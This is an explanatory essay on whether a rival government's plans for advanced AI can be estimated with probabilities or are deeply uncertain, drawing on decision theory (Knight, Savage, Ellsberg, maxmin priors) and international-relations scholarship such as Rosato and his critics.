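# Whether a rival's AI intentions are deeply uncertain or merely hard to estimate

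## What is the disagreement about a rival's AI intentions?

Governments planning for advanced artificial intelligence have to make assumptions about what other governments will do with it. The United States mostly has to make them about China, and China about the United States. Much of the planning concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Some strategists fear that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others and keep that position. If they are right, misjudging a rival's intentions could do serious harm. A government might lose the race because it didn't expect its rival to compete, or enter a race that its rival would gladly have called off.

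People disagree about how much anyone can know about a rival government's plans for AI. On the deep-uncertainty view, the evidence cannot justify any probability for what the government will do, because it changes its plans, argues over them internally and adapts them to what others do. On the estimation view, governments are steady enough that intelligence agencies and careful readers of published doctrine can estimate their plans, with errors, as they estimate other things about foreign states.

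Suppose a government is considering a two-year limit on its most advanced AI training, and its advisers ask whether the rival would exploit this restraint. American officials would be asking about Beijing, and Chinese officials about Washington. "Exploit" here means deliberately using the two years to gain a lead. A rival that kept to its existing schedule would also close some of the gap, but that wouldn't count as exploiting the limit.

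### Capability, goal, intention and type

Everyday talk about what a country "wants" conflates several ideas. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of English- and Chinese-language research on the subject, proposes that any theory of intentions must define them separately from motives, preferences, goals and grand strategy.

A government's capability is what it is able to do, which here means whether it has the chips, electricity and engineers to train a much stronger system within two years. Its goal is what its plans are meant to achieve, such as safety from attack or the survival of the ruling party. Its intention is what it plans to do with the chips and engineers once the other side slows down. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, a player's type is its hidden preferences. A restrained type would rather see both sides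 hold back than lead alone, and an aggressive type would rather lead.

Knowing one of these does not tell you the others. A rival with plenty of chips, whose goal is never to be at the other side's mercy, might plan to sprint during the two years because a lead brings safety. It might equally plan to match the limit, if its leaders think an unrestrained race is the greater danger. Present behaviour does not reveal the rival's type either, because before any limit exists, a restrained government and an aggressive one may both be training at full speed. A restrained government may also plan to sprint because it expects the other side to cheat, so a rival of a mild type can have an intention that looks hostile.

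### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The idea that some uncertainty cannot be measured goes back to Knight (1921), an economist who was trying to explain why businesses make profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he pointed out that a champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but that a nearly constant share of them does. The maker can therefore treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labour, and pass it on to the customer. This sort of uncertainty does not disrupt anyone's plans, so Knight looked for the sort that does.

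Knight sorted probability judgments into three kinds. An *a priori* probability comes from reasoning about how a thing works. For example, we know without throwing a perfect die that it has one chance in six of showing a six. A statistical probability comes from counting. An insurer can't deduce how many buildings in a town will burn this year, but can predict the number roughly from records of past fires. Knight called the third kind an estimate, where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer works through costs and likely demand, but the decision is so unlike others that there are too few similar cases to tabulate. The manufacturer will still feel more or less confident, and Knight thought this confidence mattered a great deal in practice, though he denied that it measured a real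 chance.

Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". In current terms, risk means that the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities are well founded, while Knightian uncertainty means that the evidence does not justify any particular probability. The test question looks much more like the factory than the die, because there is no record of past two-year AI limits and how the rival responded to them.

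But two of Knight's qualifications complicate any appeal to him. He held that the kinds of probability he distinguished shade into one another, and that people probably never make a judgment without some basis of comparison. Anyone who accepts a loose enough resemblance can find a class of similar cases, such as past arms-control agreements, and can also group cases by analyst and check how often the same one has been right before. Knight also conceded that in a single isolated case, the distinction between risk and uncertainty doesn't affect conduct, since people turn their confidence into a probability and act on it either way. He doubted that sensible people treat many decisions as isolated, but he made an exception for decisions on which someone's whole fortune or life depends. A choice about superintelligence is arguably such a decision, so Knight supports the deep-uncertainty view less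 than its vocabulary suggests. Whether every event has some probability, however little anyone knows about it, is a separate and older dispute.

Policy planners use a wider term. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, define deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

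- the right model of how the main forces at work relate to each other;
- the probabilities to put on the important unknowns in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Advisers may disagree about all of these on the test question. They may disagree about whether a limit reassures a rival or tempts it (the model), how likely exploitation is (the probabilities), and whether a rival's lead would be worse than an unrestrained race (the values). The definition is broader than Knight's because it includes values and because disagreement is enough to meet it. An analyst might hold a well-founded probability and still be working under deep uncertainty if colleagues with a say in the decision reject it.

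These ideas go with two ways of making decisions. In Bayesian analysis, a decision-maker gives each possibility a probability and revises it using Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. They then choose the option with the best expected result, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A decision-maker using a robust rule looks for an option with acceptable results across many possibilities, without relying on a single probability for each. There are several robust rules, and they sometimes lead to different choices.

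### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts divide what they do not know into secrets and mysteries. Nye (1996), in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, explained the distinction to a commission on American intelligence after chairing the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US government's joint intelligence estimates. A secret is something a spy could steal, like the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. A mystery cannot be stolen, because the people a spy would steal it from do not know the answer either. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, would still be in power a year later, which Yeltsin himself did not know.

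Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, calls the kind that can be stolen "puzzles". His foreword to Moore's *Sensemaking* (2011) gives an example of a mystery that is close to the present subject, which is whether North Korea would agree to end its nuclear programme. Even Kim Jong Il, its leader at the time, could not have said, because the answer depended on things that had not happened yet.

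A rival's intention may be hard to estimate for four different reasons, and they fall on different sides of this line.

| Why the intention is hard to estimate | What it would look like on the test question | Secret or mystery? |
|---|---|---|
| The government conceals it | Leaders have decided to sprint and are hiding the decision | Secret |
| It may change | Leaders mean to hold back now, but a technical breakthrough in month ten changes their minds | Mystery |
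| The government is divided | The armed forces want to sprint and the diplomats want to match the limit | Each camp's position is a secret; which camp will win is a mystery |
| It depends on what we do | Leaders are waiting to see how strict the limit is | Mystery, unless they have already settled what to do in each case |

A rival's intentions can be hard to know because the rival conceals them. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent missiles to Cuba under the code name ANADYR. People in Moscow knew the plan, but American intelligence collection missed its opening stages entirely. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* treats the episode as unusual, because intelligence problems rarely involve a secret plot of this kind. If that holds for AI, better spying would answer only part of the test question.

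Dependence on the other side's conduct is the oddest of the four. Treverton describes it in *Risks and Riddles* (Smithsonian magazine, 2007), an article about terrorism. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 chose aircraft because they had found gaps in American aviation security, so the threat "depends on us". A rival government might similarly shape its AI plans around whatever a limit on training still allows. The test question is what the rival would do *if* we limit training, which partly accounts for this dependence. But the rival might respond differently to a limit that inspectors can check than to one that rests on a promise.

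Whether something is a secret or a mystery does not determine whether it has a well-founded probability, as Knight's simplest examples show. Nobody knows how the next throw of a die will land, which makes it a mystery in Nye's sense, yet the probability of each outcome is as well founded as any. In another example, a man knows only that an urn contains both red and black balls. Whoever filled the urn knows the proportions, so they are a secret. The man has no evidence for any particular figure, though Knight grants that if he had to bet he would have to treat the colours as equally likely.

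So none of the four reasons settles whether a probability is justified. A concealed plan may leave many traces or none, and a government may change its plans often but at a rate historians can count. Treverton thinks analysts should still give a best estimate of a mystery, along with scenarios that test how much the estimate depends on critical factors. He compares analysts to doctors, who start with a patient's history, form a rough probability of disease and revise it after each test. He separates out a harder class, "complexities", in which many small actors, such as terrorist groups, respond to shifting circumstances and there is no history or pattern to go on. The Chinese and American governments differ from such groups because they have long records, although their rivalry over superintelligence has a much shorter one.

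### The two views at their strongest

Defenders of the deep-uncertainty view can accept that Beijing and Washington both want security and are both spending heavily on AI. They claim that this evidence fits too many possible plans to justify any particular probability for what a rival intends. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable basis for judging its intentions. Katzenstein (2025), in *“An Imaginary Knowledge of the Perfect Truth” Meets the Risk-Uncertainty Conundrum*, goes further and calls the attempt to convert uncertainty into risk "a fruitless quest". He lists events that surprised specialists, including the collapse of the Soviet Union. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, had bet that the country would last another century. Such a list is weaker evidence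 than it seems, because it doesn't show how often forecasters were right. Katzenstein's point about future technologies bears more directly on AI. He argues that when a technology hasn't been invented yet, we don't know the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

The estimation view does not require certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, accept that no one can foresee China's stance toward the United States fifteen years ahead. They argue that analysts should describe such uncertainty with likelihoods instead of trying to remove it, and they show how easily the usual incentives discourage this. An analyst in 2012 might have thought it 60 per cent likely that Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, would survive the year in power. If her superiors score her on whether a single prediction comes true, she can say he will stay and expect 0.6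 points. If she honestly reports both likelihoods and earns points equal to the likelihood she gave to whatever happens, she can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so she scores better by hiding her doubt. Some famous intelligence failures might therefore have happened because analysts didn't report their uncertainty, not because they had no estimate to give.

On this view, a rival's published doctrine, budgets and building sites count as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts at 40 per cent that the rival would exploit a limit. She then learns that it is building a far larger data centre than its announced plans require, and judges that a government preparing to exploit a limit is twice as likely to do this as one that is not. The odds move from 40:60 to 80:60, so her probability rises to about 57 per cent. A defender of deep uncertainty would accept the arithmetic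 but object to the 40 per cent and the "twice", because the analyst had to supply both, and another competent analyst might have chosen quite different numbers on the same evidence.

The two views lead to different advice. A strategist who believes in deep uncertainty puts little effort into predicting whether the rival will exploit the limit and a lot into designing a limit that would be tolerable if it did. Lempert and colleagues note that robust strategies are often adaptive, changing as information comes in. The strategist might therefore limit training for six months at a time, keep chips and staff ready to resume, and insist on inspections. But believing in deep uncertainty need not lead to restraint. Rosato starts from the same doubts about reading intentions and concludes that competition will remain the norm among states.

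A strategist who trusts estimates would spend the money on estimating the chance of exploitation. If that chance were low enough, given the harm exploitation would do, the strategist could accept the full two years and skip some of the expensive precautions. If it were high, the strategist would refuse the limit or demand better terms. Much of the disagreement between the two strategists is about these precautions. They are wasted if the rival was restrained all along, but skipping them could be disastrous if the estimate was wrong.

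## Can a probability be put on any event, however little is known?

The analyst watching the rival's data centre had to supply her own starting figure of 40 per cent. Many Bayesians would say that she has such a figure for every event she can describe, because her choices reveal one whether or not she has ever thought about it. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, developed this idea separately in the 1920s and 1930s. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, set out its standard form in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. On their view, a probability measures how strongly a person expects something, so she can have one even when there are no records to count.

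### Getting a probability out of someone's bets

Suppose an official insists that she has no idea whether the rival would exploit a two-year limit. A questioner offers her $100 if she wins one of two bets. She can bet that the rival will exploit the limit, or that she will draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of which are red. If she prefers to bet on the rival, the questioner replaces some of the other balls with red ones and asks again. If she switches to the urn once it holds more than 40 red balls, she is treating exploitation as a 40 per cent chance, even though she said she had no idea.

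For de Finetti, her degree of belief is instead the price, as a share of the prize, at which she would take either side of a bet. If it is 40 per cent, she will buy or sell, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if the rival exploits the limit.

Her prices have to obey the rules of probability, or an opponent can guarantee that she loses money. Philosophers call a set of bets that does this a Dutch book. Suppose one adviser tells her that exploitation is 40 per cent likely, another tells her that restraint is 70 per cent likely, and she adopts both figures without noticing that they add up to 110 per cent. The opponent can sell her a ticket on each at those prices, and she will pay more for the pair than they can return.

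| Ticket | Her gain if the rival exploits the limit | Her gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $100 if the rival exploits; she pays $40 | +$60 | −$40 |
| Pays $100 if the rival does not exploit; she pays $70 | −$70 | +$30 |
| Both together | −$10 | −$10 |

Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $110 to get $100 back. If her figures added up to less than 100 per cent, the opponent would buy both tickets from her instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to exploit anyone who breaks the other basic rules, for example by pricing a certainty at less than 100 per cent. In 1955 John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if her prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss.

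Savage started from preferences between courses of action and listed seven conditions that he thought a reasonable person would want to meet. He then proved that anyone who meets them acts as though she had one definite set of probabilities and chose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much she wants each result. One of these conditions, the sure-thing principle, is particularly important here. If two options give the same result in some event, changing that shared result should not change which option she prefers.

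By the 1960s many economists had adopted this approach. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty, arguing that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event" (quoted by the economist John Kay in *Radical Uncertainty*).

### How much the betting argument proves

The Dutch book argument shows that a person's probabilities should be consistent with each other, but not that the evidence supports them. If one official puts exploitation at 5 per cent and restraint at 95, and a colleague reverses the numbers, no set of bets can guarantee either of them a loss. The argument therefore gives neither a reason to change, even though at least one of them must have a poor grasp of the rival.

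Kay objects to an earlier step in the argument, where the official starts betting. Rational people don't bet on most things, he says, and the sensible response to uncertainty is usually "I don't know". They also have good reason to suspect anyone who offers a bet, since that person may well know more than they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that an inconsistent person can always avoid the loss by refusing to bet.

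A government can't refuse in quite this way. If it doesn't decide on a limit, its laboratories carry on training, and how that turns out also depends on what the rival does. But a forced choice reveals much less than de Finetti's prices do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is worth 10 to the government if the rival holds back and −8 if the rival exploits it, while carrying on is worth 0. The limit has the better expected result whenever the chance of exploitation is below 10/18, or about 56 per cent. A government that adopts the limit has therefore acted as if the chance were below 56 per cent, but that could mean 5 per cent or 50.

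The Dutch book argument yields a single number only if we assume that the official will buy and sell a ticket at the same price. Suppose instead that she puts the probability of exploitation at 20 to 50 per cent. She'll pay up to $20 for the ticket on exploitation but won't sell it for less than $50. Restraint is then 50 to 80 per cent likely, so she'll pay up to $50 for that ticket and sell it for $80 or more. An opponent who sells her both tickets receives at most $70 and has to pay out $100. One who buys both pays her at least $130 and gets $100 back. Nobody can make her lose for certain, although she'll turn down some bets that would have been good ones. I think this is the most important gap in the betting argument, because a person can be consistent without having a single probability.

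### Keynes on war and Ellsberg's urn

John Maynard Keynes did not think a probability could be calculated for every event. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) ranked several things by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He ranked the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention as the most uncertain, and wrote that for these there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

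The war came two and a half years later and depended largely on what one government intended. The test question combines that sort of unknown with a new invention. Still, Keynes asserted the point in this passage without arguing for it. A newspaper reader in 1937 could reasonably have thought a European war within ten years more likely than a war between the United States and Canada, so the evidence supported comparisons even if it didn't support a figure. Keynes also accepted that people have to act, and that they then behave as if they had weighed each outcome by its probability. He and Friedman could therefore agree about a lot of behaviour, but they differed over whether the implied probabilities have any basis.

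Daniel Ellsberg found choices that don't fit Friedman's description at all. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then an analyst at RAND working on nuclear strategy. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody tells you. Someone draws one ball, and you choose between tickets that pay $100:

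- Ticket A wins on red, and ticket B wins on black.
- Ticket C wins on red or yellow, and ticket D wins on black or yellow.

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred A to B and D to C. The chance of winning is exactly one third for A and exactly two thirds for D, but for B and C it depends on the unknown mix.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If you prefer A to B because you think it is more likely to win, you consider red more probable than black. If you prefer D to C for the same reason, you consider black or yellow more probable than red or yellow. Yellow is on both sides of that comparison, so you must also consider black more probable than red, which contradicts your first choice. The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100 on it, so changing that shared payment should not reverse your preference between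 red and black.

People make mistakes in puzzles like this, so Ellsberg gave his subjects, who included several leading theorists, time to think and a chance to change their answers. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's conditions. Others broke them, and some of these felt guilty about it while others stood by their choices. Savage himself was in the last group when Ellsberg tested him in 1958. This doesn't prove that the choices are rational, but it counts against Savage's claim that a reasonable person would accept his conditions on reflection.

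Ellsberg called a situation ambiguous when a person has some information but little confidence in any particular probabilities. Under his decision rule, she judges each option by a weighted average of the result expected on her best estimate and the worst result expected on any estimate she considers reasonable. The more she trusts her best estimate, the more weight she gives it. Similarly, intelligence analysts report how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgment.

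### Replacing the single number with a set

Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal article 1989) gave the urn choices a foundation like Savage's. A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing new evidence. In their model, the chooser knows too little to settle on one prior, so she keeps a set of them. She calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in the set and judges the option by the lowest figure.

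For the urn, the set contains every mix from no black balls to 60. If we count utility in dollars, A is worth $33.33 under every mix, B is worth between $0 and $66.67, C is worth at least $33.33, and D is always worth $66.67. She judges each bet by its lowest value, so she prefers A to B and D to C, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did.

Gilboa and Schmeidler had to weaken the standard independence condition to allow this. Under that condition, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with any third option. They require this only when the third option gives the same result whatever happens, because mixing in other options can provide a hedge. A ticket on black and a ticket on yellow are each worth nothing in the worst case, but half of each pays $50 on 60 of the 90 balls, which is worth $33.33 however many of the 60 are black. They add a condition, uncertainty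 aversion, under which a mix of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They then prove that anyone who meets their conditions acts as though she had one definite set of priors, unless she is indifferent between everything. A range of probabilities can therefore be inferred from someone's choices, just as a single probability can, but it doesn't follow that the evidence supports either.

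*Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs the worst-case rule with a stricter standard, on which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every prior in the set. The invented limit is worth 10, or −8 if it is exploited. If the chance of exploitation lies between 20 and 50 per cent, the limit's expected value runs from 6.4 down to 1, so it is the better option under every prior and there's no need to decide which prior is right. If the range extends to 60 per cent, the value falls to −0.8 at the top. The limit is then better under some priors and worse under others, and the worst-case rule rejects it. So even a wide range can be enough to settle a decision, depending on where it lies.

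### When new evidence makes things worse

Representing beliefs as sets of probabilities causes problems when people learn new information. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argued that anyone who accepts the urn choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information and caring about sunk costs.

The urn shows how this can happen. Suppose you hold ticket D (black or yellow), and someone who has seen the ball offers to tell you whether it is yellow. If it is, C and D both win. If it isn't, C becomes a bet on red and D a bet on black. After you update every prior in the set, the chance of red is at least one third, while the chance of black might be zero, so by the worst-case rule you would swap D for C. You know in advance that you'll be at least as happy with C whatever you hear, yet you prefer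 D now. If you expect to swap, hearing the information reduces the value of your plan from $66.67 to $33.33, so you would pay up to $33 not to hear it.

You could avoid this by resolving to keep D. But then, even after learning that the ball isn't yellow, you would be choosing between red and black based on what the tickets would have paid on yellow, which is much like basing a decision on a sunk cost.

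In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Klaus Nehring (2009) agreed that the existing literature had failed to explain the urn choices as rational. But Nehring thought that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, and that a robust choice may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions because it depends on context. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite, replying in the same issue of Economics and Philosophy (2009), thought it could be more rational to admit that one lacks the information for a prior than to pretend to have one. In their closing response, *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) granted that Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

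A government with a single prior will follow its plan consistently, but the plan may rest on a made-up figure. Using a range of priors lets a government be more honest about its evidence, but if it reapplies the worst-case rule at each six-monthly review, it may abandon its plan for reasons it foresaw at the start. It would do better to decide in advance which findings would end the limit.

*The ambiguity aversion literature* also suggests that people make the urn choices because they have learned to be wary where someone can manipulate the odds, and they carry this habit into experiments where nobody can. If that's right, it is a reason to discount the urn choices as evidence against Savage. It is a much weaker reason to discount caution about a rival government, which can conceal its plans and mislead the people estimating them.

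Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, whichever way it turns out. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, known as dilation, in 1993. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of exploitation at 30 to 70 per cent, then checks whether the rival is building an unusually large data centre. She thinks a restrained rival would build one 20 per cent of the time. A rival preparing to exploit the limit might build openly or avoid anything conspicuous, so she can only put the chance of it building one at 20 to 80 per cent. If she finds a data centre, applying Bayes' theorem across these figures gives a 30 to 90 per cent chance of exploitation. If she finds none, the range is 10 to 70 per cent. She therefore knows before she looks that either result will widen her range from 40 percentage points to 60.

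Looking has widened her range because she doesn't know what a data centre would mean, even though each starting figure in the range has moved exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. If she knew that a rival preparing to exploit would build one 80 per cent of the time, her range would shrink to about 63 to 90 per cent if she found one and 10 to 37 per cent if she didn't. Dilation is therefore a poor reason to go back to a single number, which would only hide what she doesn't know. It does suggest that more surveillance won't necessarily help a government that has no settled view of how its rival behaves.

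### When the list of possibilities is incomplete

Everyone in Ellsberg's experiment knew that the ball would be red, black or yellow, but strategists thinking about superintelligence have no complete list of possibilities. They might consider that the rival could sprint, match the limit or keep to its existing schedule, and then in month ten somebody discovers a training method that needs so few chips that the limit no longer restrains anyone. If the probabilities of the listed possibilities add up to 100 per cent, everything else has a probability of zero. Bayes' theorem can't raise that probability when new evidence arrives, because it updates by multiplication.

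Savage knew his theory had limits of this kind. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first completely would require a person to foresee every possible state of the world and choose a policy for the rest of her life, which Savage thought ridiculous. He meant his theory for "small worlds", simplified situations in which a person can list the relevant possibilities and the result of each action in each one.

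An obvious repair is to add a catch-all, "something we haven't thought of", and give it perhaps 10 per cent. The probabilities then add up to 100 per cent, and nothing has a probability of zero merely because nobody thought of it. But the government can't say how likely any piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true, so it has little basis for revising the 10 per cent. It also can't say how good or bad a limit would be in that case. Suppose the listed possibilities contribute 3 to the limit's expected value, and the limit's value under the catch-all could be anything from −100 to 10. At 10 per cent, the catch-all contributes between −10 and 1. The total then lies between −7 and 4, so whether the limit is worth adopting depends on a value the government can't estimate.

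Another repair is to wait and revise the probabilities when a new possibility turns up. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. It lowers the old probabilities in proportion, so their ratio stays the same. If exploitation stood at 40 per cent and restraint at 60, and the new possibility gets 20, the old figures fall to 32 and 48. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. It also fits the test question badly in some cases, because a cheap new training method might make exploitation more tempting and so change the ratio. And it can't help a government prepare for a surprise, because it applies only after the new possibility has turned up.

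These problems affect the test question less than one might expect. The rival either exploits the limit or doesn't, so the list of answers is complete. But an analyst may not know all the routes to each answer, or all the consequences. If she estimates the chance of exploitation by adding up the probabilities of the routes she can think of, her figure will probably be too low. She may also be badly wrong about what is at stake if she values the limit by its foreseeable results.

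### Do students of world politics turn uncertainty into risk?

Katzenstein uses Savage's idea of small worlds to criticize the study of world politics. He argues that scholars either count past frequencies or assume that people are rational and hold subjective probabilities. In his view, both methods confine scholars to small worlds of risk, so events keep stunning them. One example he gives is the advice of prominent American economists to Russia in the early 1990s. He says they relied on models that included only risks and overlooked the uncertainties of an unprecedented experiment. Between 1991 and 1994, the life expectancy of Russian men fell from 64 to 57.

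This is a strong warning against trusting a model just because it is precise. It's weaker evidence against assigning probabilities, since a Bayesian could say the economists should have given failure a much higher chance because nobody had tried such a thing before. Katzenstein's use of Savage has a similar weakness. He treats small worlds as the domain of risk, but Savage designed his theory for cases in which nobody knows the odds. Ellsberg's urn is an extremely small world, yet the number of black balls in it is still uncertain in Knight's sense.

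Katzenstein also discusses nuclear deterrence, which is closer to the subject of this report. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, described threats that leave "something to chance", where a state raises the danger of a war that neither side fully controls. Katzenstein takes this as a sign that uncertainty has entered the calculation. But people can lack control over an outcome and still know its probability, as in roulette.

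Katzenstein also describes the field as more uniform than it is. According to Matejova and Shesterinina, rationalists understand uncertainty as a lack of information, constructivists as a lack of shared meaning, institutionalists as too much information, and critical scholars as many possible interpretations. Only the rationalist version is easy to express as a probability. Katzenstein acknowledges that critical scholars stress uncertainty, so his complaint is about the mainstream.

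It is harder to know when to follow his advice. He concedes that we can tell with some confidence whether we faced risk or uncertainty only afterwards. He accepts that probabilities can in principle be calculated for "known unknowns", where people know what they don't know, and whether a rival would exploit a limit appears to be one of these. But he also cites terrorism as a case where the events are known and nobody can calculate their probabilities. A strategist who accepted all this would have good reason to distrust a confident forecast, but could not tell in advance which questions to stop forecasting.

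### Three claims about missing probabilities

People who say that no probability can be put on a rival's AI intentions may mean that nobody can state a number, that the evidence doesn't justify one, or that nobody knows all the possibilities. The arguments above apply differently to each of these claims.

The official with the urn stated a number in a few minutes, and anyone willing to answer her questioner could do the same. Someone may refuse, as Kay recommends, or may give a range, but these are decisions about how to respond to weak evidence.

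The claim that the evidence justifies no single number still stands, at least for the test question. The betting argument doesn't refute it, because very different numbers can equally avoid a sure loss. The objections to sets of probabilities don't refute it either, since they concern how to make choices and revise probabilities when the evidence is poor. But the claim doesn't imply that all numbers are equally good. The evidence might rule out 2 per cent and 98 per cent without settling between 30 and 50. Choosing the ends of a range also takes judgment, and an analyst who can't defend 40 per cent may find it nearly as hard to defend a range that stops at exactly 50.

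People can put a probability on a yes-or-no question even though nobody knows all the possibilities. That gap in knowledge will probably remain for any plan that depends on technology nobody has invented, and it makes the consequences hard to value, which can matter more to the decision than the probability does.

The view that a rival's AI intentions are deeply uncertain remains a serious position even if its defenders accept that probabilities can be put on those intentions. Those who favor estimation can likewise accept a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and still hold that evidence narrows the range enough to guide a choice. The two sides then disagree about how wide the range should be for a particular government, and only evidence about that government can settle the disagreement.

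## Can a government know what its rival intends, now and later?

An analyst needs a wider range of probabilities when outsiders can learn less about a rival government. Rosato thinks they can learn very little. He made the case in the 2014 article, condensed it in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) and expanded it in a book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). He writes about plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. The test question is broader, since a rival could exploit a limit on training without threatening anybody, but most of his reasons apply to it.

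### Rosato's reasons for doubt

Only a few people know how a government plans to use force against a major rival. They want to keep the plans secret, they face little pressure to reveal them, and they can lie if someone asks. Rosato thinks this is true even of open democracies such as the United States.

This reason fits some AI plans better than others. A few leaders could keep secret what they would do with a finished superintelligence. But a two-year sprint needs chips, power stations and thousands of engineers, so many people would know part of the plan and outsiders could see some of the construction. Irfan (2023) raises a separate doubt in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, a review of Rosato's book. Intentions belong to individual minds, and Irfan wants a clearer account of how several leaders' intentions add up to a state's. If the leaders disagree about a limit,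 there may be no single plan to discover.

Governments also have reasons to mislead. One that plans to attack wants to look peaceful so that its victims relax, while a peaceful one may want to look dangerous so that others leave it alone. On the test question, a rival's promise to match the limit wouldn't reveal much, because a rival that meant to exploit the limit would promise the same thing. Nor would a threat to race, since a rival that meant to match the limit might make one to discourage cheating.

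Rosato doubts that outsiders can infer a state's plans from the kind of state it is. He says scholars with full access to the archives still dispute whether imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even a correct answer would not show what they planned, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals. He also denies that democracies are more peaceful than other states, since their leaders can use their privileged information and authority to get the policies they want.

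Rosato thinks conduct is no better a guide to intentions. States rarely make deep arms cuts, because these would leave them vulnerable. They also can't show peaceful intent by buying only defensive weapons, because nobody can reliably tell these from offensive ones, as governments found at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. AI makes this harder, since a model that finds flaws in software can help to repair them or to attack through them. Rosato adds that joining an institution proves little. His reason, that bodies such as the United Nations have not explicitly required members to renounce force, is too strong, because the UN Charter obliges members to refrain from using force against each other. But powerful members have broken that rule and can veto any penalty.

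All of this concerns a government's present plans. Rosato considers its future plans, the ones it will have after it rethinks its present ones. These are much harder to know. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may change their minds because of a shift in power, a realignment of allies or a new technology. Past conduct is a good guide only if the leader, the goals, and the domestic and international situations all stay the same.

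He concludes that great powers can "rarely if ever be confident" that their peers have benign intentions. The book tests this on cases that other scholars had treated as examples of trust:

- Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time (1871–90);
- Britain and the United States (1895–1906);
- France and Germany, and Japan and the United States (both 1919–30);
- the Soviet Union and the United States (1985–90).

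In each case, Rosato finds that both sides remained acutely uncertain and kept competing for security. He expects the same of China and the United States.

### The replies from Glaser, Kydd, Haas and Owen

Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen (2015) challenged the article in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal. Haas and Owen both study how ideology affects relations between states. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for reviews of scholarship on international security, Owen's work links ideology to fear, because leaders who hold one ideology may worry that a state devoted to another will stir up that ideology's sympathisers in their own country. If so, a shared ideology removes one reason for hostility and is some evidence of benign plans.

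Rosato answers that states with the same ideology have fought each other too often. In the First World War, by his count, liberal Germany fought four other liberal great powers. Such examples show that a shared ideology doesn't guarantee peace, but it would still be evidence of peaceful intentions if states that share one fight each other less often than other states do. In any case, the American and Chinese governments don't share an ideology, which on Owen's account gives each an extra reason to fear the other.

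Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have argued that a restrained government can show its restraint by, for example, cutting its forces or passing up an easy chance to expand. An aggressive government would give up much more by taking these steps, because they weaken its ability to attack. Rosato and others object that such gestures face a "Goldilocks problem". When states distrust each other, a gesture is too dangerous even for a restrained government to make, and if a gesture is safe, an aggressive government will make it too and wait for a better opportunity.

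Rosato argues against the optimists again in a chapter of the book, *Against Optimism*. He rejects, among other arguments, the claims that several weak clues can together be a dependable guide and that a state's present intentions are good evidence of its future ones.

### Doubt is weaker than having no probability

An analyst who thinks a rival is 70 per cent likely to be restrained isn't confident that it is, and she can agree with Rosato that she shouldn't be. Rosato's conclusion rules out probabilities close to 100 per cent, but a Bayesian can accept that and still assign a lower one.

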